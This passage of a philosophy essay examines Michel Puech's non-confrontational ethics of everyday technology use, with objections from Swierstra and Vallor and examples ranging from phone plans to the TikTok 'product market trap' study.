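Puech sums up his advice on consumption in two values, satiety and frugality. He defines satiety as "being able to have enough" and frugality as "caring about satiety", meaning the continuing effort to keep that ability. Seneca told Lucilius that the proper limit to wealth is to have first what is necessary and then what is enough. Puech thinks this advice has become harder to follow because industrial societies have reached a relative abundance that people have little practice handling.

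Puech estimates that even in industrialised countries this abundance reaches only 80 percent of the population. For the rest, he can cite Duane Elgin's *Voluntary Simplicity*, which distinguishes poverty, which is involuntary and debilitating, from simplicity, which people choose and which lets them live well. The distinction keeps Puech from praising poverty, but it offers the poor no exercise to practise.

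Puech's best illustration is buying a mobile phone. The buyer chooses between a pay-as-you-go account and a fixed-rate subscription, perhaps an unlimited one with a free new phone every year, and between a smartphone and a "dumbphone" that only makes calls and sends texts. People usually compare cost, needs and prestige. Puech adds the small consequences of being permanently online, reachable, informed and spammed.

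Suppose a teacher has a phone that still works, and a shop offers her a smartphone with an unlimited plan. Seneca's remark about bills applies because the bill for the plan will show the money it takes but not the hours. To practise satiety, she asks how many calls and how much news are enough for an ordinary week. If she needs only a little, pay-as-you-go will cover it and give her a reason to consider whether each call is worth making, which an unlimited plan takes away. To practise frugality, she keeps caring about that limit after she leaves the shop. But if her mother is ill, being reachable may be what she cares about, and she should get the smartphone. Used this way, Puech's method gives different answers to different people, which his blanket advice about Facebook did not.

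Puech says buyers are accountable only for the "micro-values" they put into practice themselves, not for the frenzy of corporations. But the teacher does not fully control how reachable she is. If she has a dumbphone and her school announces timetable changes in a group chat at night, she will miss them, and her colleagues will have to ring her. Like a hockey player who is the only one to wear a helmet, she is at a disadvantage that would disappear if everybody changed together.

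### Three kinds of power

Puech's 2016 book distinguishes power over the outer world (technology), power over other people (politics and domination), and power over oneself (ethics and wisdom). This distinction lets him explain what a rule could and could not do for the teacher. In his chapter for Loeve and colleagues, he argues that modern societies look for a technical solution first, turn to laws if they find none, and leave people to change themselves only as a last resort. He illustrates this with smoking, and the same scheme can be extended to the teacher's phone.

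| Power | Smoking | A phone that interrupts the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Over the outer world | Electronic cigarettes, nicotine patches | A setting that silences notifications |
| Over other people | Smoking bans, tobacco taxes, warnings on packets | A law on work messages after hours |
| Over oneself | Quitting the addiction | Deciding when to be reachable, and keeping to it |

On this scheme, regulation and wisdom belong to different levels. A ban can stop people from smoking in a restaurant, but they may still want a cigarette and light one outside. Even a good law is something some people impose on others, so improving it cannot turn it into self-command. Puech therefore sees little point in writing better rules.

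The distinction is sound, but it does not show that people can do without the other two powers. Trials have found that nicotine patches and similar products raise a smoker's chance of quitting by about half. Puech himself says that a smoker quits by constructing "the internal and external environment" needed to succeed, and a smoke-free bar is part of that external environment. Laws can also give the teacher room to practise. Since 2017, French companies with at least 50 employees have had to negotiate over a right to disconnect from work messages. If they reach no agreement, the employer must draw up a charter. Puech would expect that charter to be pinned to a wall and ignored, and it may be. But an agreement that colleagues kept would let a careful person switch off without suffering for it.

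The ancient sources connected self-command with government much more closely than Puech does. In Plato's *Alcibiades*, a dialogue Foucault discussed at length, Socrates tells an ambitious young man to take care of himself before he tries to govern Athens. The Confucian *Great Learning* begins with *gewu* and proceeds through self-cultivation and the family to a well-ordered state. Puech agrees with both texts that work on the self comes first, but he doesn't extend the sequence to government.

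### Vallor's more political version

Shannon Vallor, an American philosopher, drew on similar traditions in *Technology and the Virtues*, published the same year as Puech's book. She uses Aristotle, Confucianism and Buddhism to build an ethics of "technomoral" virtue for the whole world. Like Puech, she doubts the kinds of moral reasoning that dominate public policy. He thinks people ignore principles, whereas she argues that these ways of reasoning fail when technology keeps changing what our practices mean. She also worries that technological change makes virtue harder to cultivate, while Puech is more inclined to see everyday devices as equipment for training.

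Puech and Vallor differ most over institutions. Vallor wants the virtues to guide collective decisions as well as personal ones. Santa Clara University's *Virtue Ethics on the Cusp of Virtual Reality* explains that her virtue of magnanimity includes moral leadership in technology policy, research and design. Her twelve virtues also include justice and civility. In the chapter for Wiltse, Puech sets her list beside the one from his 2016 book, which consists of awareness, autonomy, harmony, humility, benevolence and courage. Only humility and courage appear on both. Elsewhere Puech ends his list with "etc.", so he may not have meant to exclude justice, but a person can practise the virtues he names without holding any office.

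Even Vallor's version may rely too much on character. *Cultivating Technomoral Interrelations*, a review of her book, argues that to carry out her proposals, philosophers would need far more power and oversight authority, as well as social and political mechanisms for changing what people value. Puech would find this harder to accept than Vallor would, because he hopes to make such power over other people unnecessary.

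## Living with technology without confrontation, and the objections

Someone who does not want power over other people still has to respond to technologies that make life worse. Puech (2015), in *A Non-confrontational Art of Living in the Technosphere and Infosphere*, recommends neither fighting them nor giving in to them. The infosphere is the information environment, which includes messages, feeds and search results. *Foundations of Science* published the article online in 2015 and in print in 2017.

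Two commentators, Erik Paredis and the Maastricht philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra, responded to Puech. Paredis's response is titled *Which Wisdom Can Change the World?* Swierstra shares many of Puech's sources and has a past in non-violent resistance, but he is not convinced by Puech's diagnosis or his remedy. Puech published a reply to Swierstra.

### Abundance, ease and the middle way

According to Swierstra, Puech thinks modern life disrupts the self. People have more options than they can sensibly compare, and devices make everything easy for them, so they end up indecisive and lost. A driver with a navigation app, for example, never has to learn the way. After some years she may be unable to cross her own town without it, though she never decided to give up that ability.

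Puech takes the remedy partly from Buddhism. Buddhists count both greed and aversion among the roots of suffering, and in his first sermon the Buddha recommended a middle way between indulgence and self-punishment. On this view, hating a device can control a person as much as craving it. Puech's practitioner selects, adapts to and reappropriates artefacts for positive reasons, such as sustainability or ease of use. The driver, who has no quarrel with the company that makes the app, might keep it for unfamiliar places but find her way around town from memory because she likes knowing where she is.

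Puech calls this ability an "existential virtuosity" and counts it as practical wisdom. "Virtuosity" suggests a musician who practises for years to improvise well.

### After technology assessment

Puech expects non-confrontation to change technology assessment, at least as scholars in the humanities practise it. Technology assessment is the systematic study of a technology's likely effects on society, usually meant to advise the people who will fund, permit or regulate the technology. According to Swierstra, Puech proposes "existential awareness" as the next step after a period of political critique and one of ethical assessment. A political critic of the navigation app would ask who decides where the traffic goes, and an ethicist would ask whether the company may keep records of people's journeys. Puech would ask the driver what she wants to be able to do for herself.

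Other French-speaking philosophers dislike the older methods, as Jean-Yves Goffi shows in a survey for the volume edited by Loeve and colleagues. Jean-Jacques Salomon, a senior official at the OECD, argued that calculating acceptable levels of risk is not enough to deal with resistance to technical change, because the calculation leaves out the values and interests at stake. Gilbert Hottois, a Belgian bioethicist, thought the problem was deeper, because if technology can modify human nature, it keeps changing the standard by which people are supposed to assess it.

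Puech has that problem too, since he believes people and their tools shape each other. After ten years with the app, the driver may sincerely not want to know her way around. Her reasons for using it are then positive and her conduct matches her values, but the app has helped form those values.

Some of these critics drew a more political conclusion than Puech. Bernadette Bensaude Vincent described official programmes on the ethical, legal and social implications of nanotechnology as the old technocratic government in a new form. She wanted citizens to deliberate about research and help shape it. Gilbert Simondon's studies of technical objects influenced most later French work in the field. He thought that norms emerge when different orders of reality clash, and that people build an ethics of technology by recognising legitimate claims that conflict. If he is right, a society that avoided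 all confrontation would lose one way of learning how to use technology wisely.

Puech is closer to another French thinker, Jacques Ellul, who recommended an ethics of "non-power", in which people learn not to do everything they can. But unlike Puech, Ellul condemned modern technology as a whole.

### Who has the problem, and who gets the cure

Swierstra suspects that the diagnosis of a self lost amid abundance applies mainly to the middle and upper classes. He is probably right about abundance, which by Puech's own estimate does not reach a fifth of the population even in industrialised countries. But ease is more widespread, because a cheap phone gives anyone endless entertainment. American surveys have found that children in poorer households spend more time on screens than children in richer ones. Poorer families may therefore suffer more from the problem while having less time for the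 exercises.

Swierstra also asks why disruption should be a problem at all, since people need it in order to learn and grow. He says it is bad in itself only for someone whose goal in life is equanimity. Many Stoics and Buddhists have had roughly that goal, so Puech could accept the description. He would still have to distinguish disruption that teaches people something from disruption that only scatters their attention. For example, moving to another country disrupts a student's habits in a way that forces her to learn new skills, while the disruption of notifications every few minutes makes it harder for her to learn any.

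Puech's remedy also seems to be meant for the wrong people. He is concerned about people who accept technology too readily, but he recommends non-confrontation, which would help people who oppose it too much. Someone who buys every new gadget is not confronting anything. The Buddhist pairing of greed with aversion offers a reply, because the same training in attention could free one person from craving and another from hostility. Swierstra allows that both acceptance and rejection may disrupt the self, but says Puech then needs a separate argument for each group. That seems right, because it is easy to see how a heavy user of social media loses direction, but much less clear that a campaigner against a new motorway does. A shared cause often gives people's lives more direction than they had before.

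### What counts as confrontation

Puech distinguishes confrontation from non-confrontation by people's reasons. As Swierstra understands him, confronting a technology means opposing it for negative reasons, to avoid harm. Swierstra asks why opposing it for positive reasons would be any less confrontational, and whether anyone can separate the two kinds of reasons in practice. The driver who likes knowing her town could just as truthfully say she is afraid of losing her sense of direction, and people who campaign for clean air are also campaigning against exhaust fumes.

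Puech might do better to classify conduct than reasons. People who avoid a product, repair an old one or build an alternative leave others free to carry on as before, while people who blockade a factory or lobby for a ban do not. This would match his distinction between power over oneself and power over others. But the two kinds of conduct often overlap, as they did for one of his own heroes. In 1930 Gandhi walked to the sea and made salt, which was illegal under the British salt monopoly. Making one's own salt is plainly a bypass, but Gandhi also confronted the government by announcing his plan to the viceroy in advance, and the authorities arrested tens of thousands of people who followed his example.

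Swierstra adds that confrontation and disruption often occur without each other. He travels to disrupt his routines, without seeking confrontation. At other times he seeks confrontation to keep his own convictions undisturbed, by debating someone when he could have had a dialogue.

### Bypassing the system

Existential awareness could either complement political and ethical assessment or replace it. Swierstra asks how a non-confrontational outlook can be compatible with these more confrontational methods if Puech wants it to complement them. He thinks Puech leans towards replacing them, because Puech adopts the slogan "Don't confront the system, but bypass it".

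Free software shows how much a bypass can achieve. In 1983 the American programmer Richard Stallman announced that he would write a free operating system, so that users would no longer depend on companies that kept their code secret. Volunteers joined him, and much of the internet now runs on software that grew out of this work and the related Linux project. But Stallman protected the bypass with a licence, based on copyright law, that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on the same freedoms. Without that rule, a company could have taken the code, improved it and kept the new version secret.

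Swierstra, who admits he is no expert on Buddhism, also worries that it may be too adaptive and conformist, an art of living for a world that was mostly beyond people's control and therefore beyond their responsibility. People in such a world could reasonably seek redemption by accepting what they could not change. Today people can change far more of their circumstances, though technology often looks inevitable to them. Someone trained in acceptance might therefore treat a company's decision as unavoidable.

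Buddhist history only partly supports this worry. Prominent Zen teachers backed Japan's wars in the 1930s and 1940s. But in 1956 B. R. Ambedkar, the chief drafter of India's constitution, became a Buddhist to reject caste, together with hundreds of thousands of Dalits, once called untouchables. In 2007 Burmese monks marched against their military government. Puech mostly borrows practices that a person can follow alone, such as attention and non-action, so Swierstra's worry applies better to the practices he selects than to Buddhism in general.

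### Problems too large for one person

Swierstra gives climate change as an example of a problem that needs a large solution. He says we will not solve it by growing our own vegetables, however tempting it is to put our energy into human-scale activities with immediate rewards. Steel and cement production causes more than a tenth of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, and few people ever choose a steel or cement supplier.

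Puech's best answer is that small acts spread, a claim he supports with Schelling's work. Rooftop solar panels are a good example for him, because a household that installs them partly bypasses the power company, and neighbours tend to follow. But in Germany, where this happened early and on a large scale, a law passed in 2000 required grid operators to buy the electricity at a fixed price for twenty years. The guarantee made the panels affordable for ordinary households, and the demand it created helped bring down their price worldwide.

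Some technologies also harm people who do not use them. In 2018 the town of Leonia, New Jersey, closed dozens of streets to non-residents at rush hour because navigation apps were sending commuters through them. A resident could not have stopped that traffic by using her own app wisely.

Armed drones are an extreme case. In the volume by Loeve and colleagues, Goffi summarises the work of the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, who objects that a drone pilot can kill from far outside the battlefield and go home in the evening. The people under the drone bear almost all the risk, and they cannot select, adapt or bypass it. Chamayou also argues that if a state no longer needs its citizens to fight, it can more easily go to war without answering to them. This would weaken Puech's idea of withdrawing consent, which works only against a power that depends on the people who withdraw it.

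Swierstra does not want politics to replace personal practice. He wants people's everyday tinkering with technologies to inform ethical assessment directly, as well as political decisions about the structural conditions for good technology. He also hopes for a world safe enough for plenty of disruption, where confrontation is productive rather than negative. Puech gives institutions a role too, but wants practice to succeed before they step in. Swierstra disagrees mainly about this order, because he thinks some practices need institutional action before they can succeed.

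### The price of leaving alone

Social media is a test of whether people can bypass a system one at a time, as Puech advised them to do with Facebook. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) studied TikTok and Instagram through experiments with college students, using real payments to give the students a reason to answer truthfully.

The researchers found that student users would pay an average of $28 for everyone, themselves included, to deactivate TikTok, and $10 for everyone to deactivate Instagram. But if other students kept their accounts, users wanted to be paid to deactivate their own for four weeks, an average of $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. An economist who looked only at those payments would conclude that both platforms make students considerably better off.

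These answers are consistent, because being the only one to leave a platform is very different from living in a world without it. If a month in which nobody uses the platform counts as zero, the averages give a rough picture of how a typical user ranks the three situations:

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the platform | $0 | $0 |
| Everybody uses it, including her | −$28 | −$10 |
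| Everybody else uses it and she leaves | −$87 | −$57 |

A user who quits alone ends up in the worst of these situations, so she has good reason to stay on a platform she would pay to see disappear. In the version published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025, Bursztyn and colleagues call this a "product market trap". They find that the platforms benefit students by the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, but leave them worse off once the measure includes the harm of being a non-user.

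This is good evidence for Swierstra's objection. The students' problem is also hard to describe as a lack of wisdom, since many of them seem to know what would be better for them but cannot get it by acting alone. The hockey players who went without helmets were in a similar trap, though in the students' case researchers put a monetary value on it.

Puech could reply that people are poor judges of what they would lose by leaving. The economist Hunt Allcott and his colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018, while most of their friends stayed. Those who left became slightly happier and used the site less afterwards. Some of the $59 may therefore reflect fear or habit, which practice could reduce. The averages also don't show which students would lose very little by leaving, and Puech's advice may suit those students well.

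People can sometimes escape a trap of this kind without a law. In the American campaign Wait Until 8th, parents promise not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, at about fourteen. The pledge takes effect only once ten families in the same grade have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a phone. This is close to what Puech wants from small communities, since nobody forces the parents to join and nobody attacks the phone companies. But the pledge works through an explicit rule with a threshold, and each parent's private resolve would not have been enough.

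### Flourishing and care

In *Wisdom in the technosphere* (2018), Puech calls the technosphere a morally disruptive environment and a "sapiential challenge", meaning a challenge to people's wisdom. He considers both the chances technology offers people to flourish and the danger of dereliction. Because the technological revolution crosses cultural boundaries, he wants philosophers to become more pragmatic and pluralistic.

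Loeve, Guchet and Bensaude Vincent (2018) contrast Puech's approach with the usual one in *Is There a French Philosophy of Technology?*, their introduction to the same volume. Assessors try to anticipate the consequences of new research, while Puech considers what a flourishing human life could be in a technological environment. His broader question is an advantage because people can avoid every harm on an assessor's list and still live badly. But the introduction also points to a limit of any ethics centred on users. Plastics, for example, go on affecting the world long after people have finished using them, so a bottle's owner experiences only a tiny part of its effects.

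In this chapter, Puech draws on care ethics as well as virtue ethics. Care ethicists, beginning with the American psychologist Carol Gilligan in 1982, focus on people's dependence on one another and on what particular people need. This suits Puech's distrust of general principles and balances the self-reliance he takes from Emerson. The parent who puts the phone away because a child wants attention is practising care as much as self-command. Berenice Fisher and Joan Tronto defined care broadly enough to include maintaining and repairing the world people live in, so care can also include mending a bicycle or keeping an old laptop running.

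Tronto, a political theorist, went on to argue that care is political. Societies leave most of the work to women and poorer people, and those who benefit can overlook it. Someone who looks after two children and a sick father may be highly skilled at care but have no time left to examine how she uses her phone. Whether she has that time depends on wages, working hours and public services, which are among the structural conditions that Swierstra wanted politics to provide.

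In his 2020 chapter for Wiltse's collection, Puech returned to individuals and their things, using the idea of "detached-attachments" to apply non-confrontation to a person's fondness for a single object.
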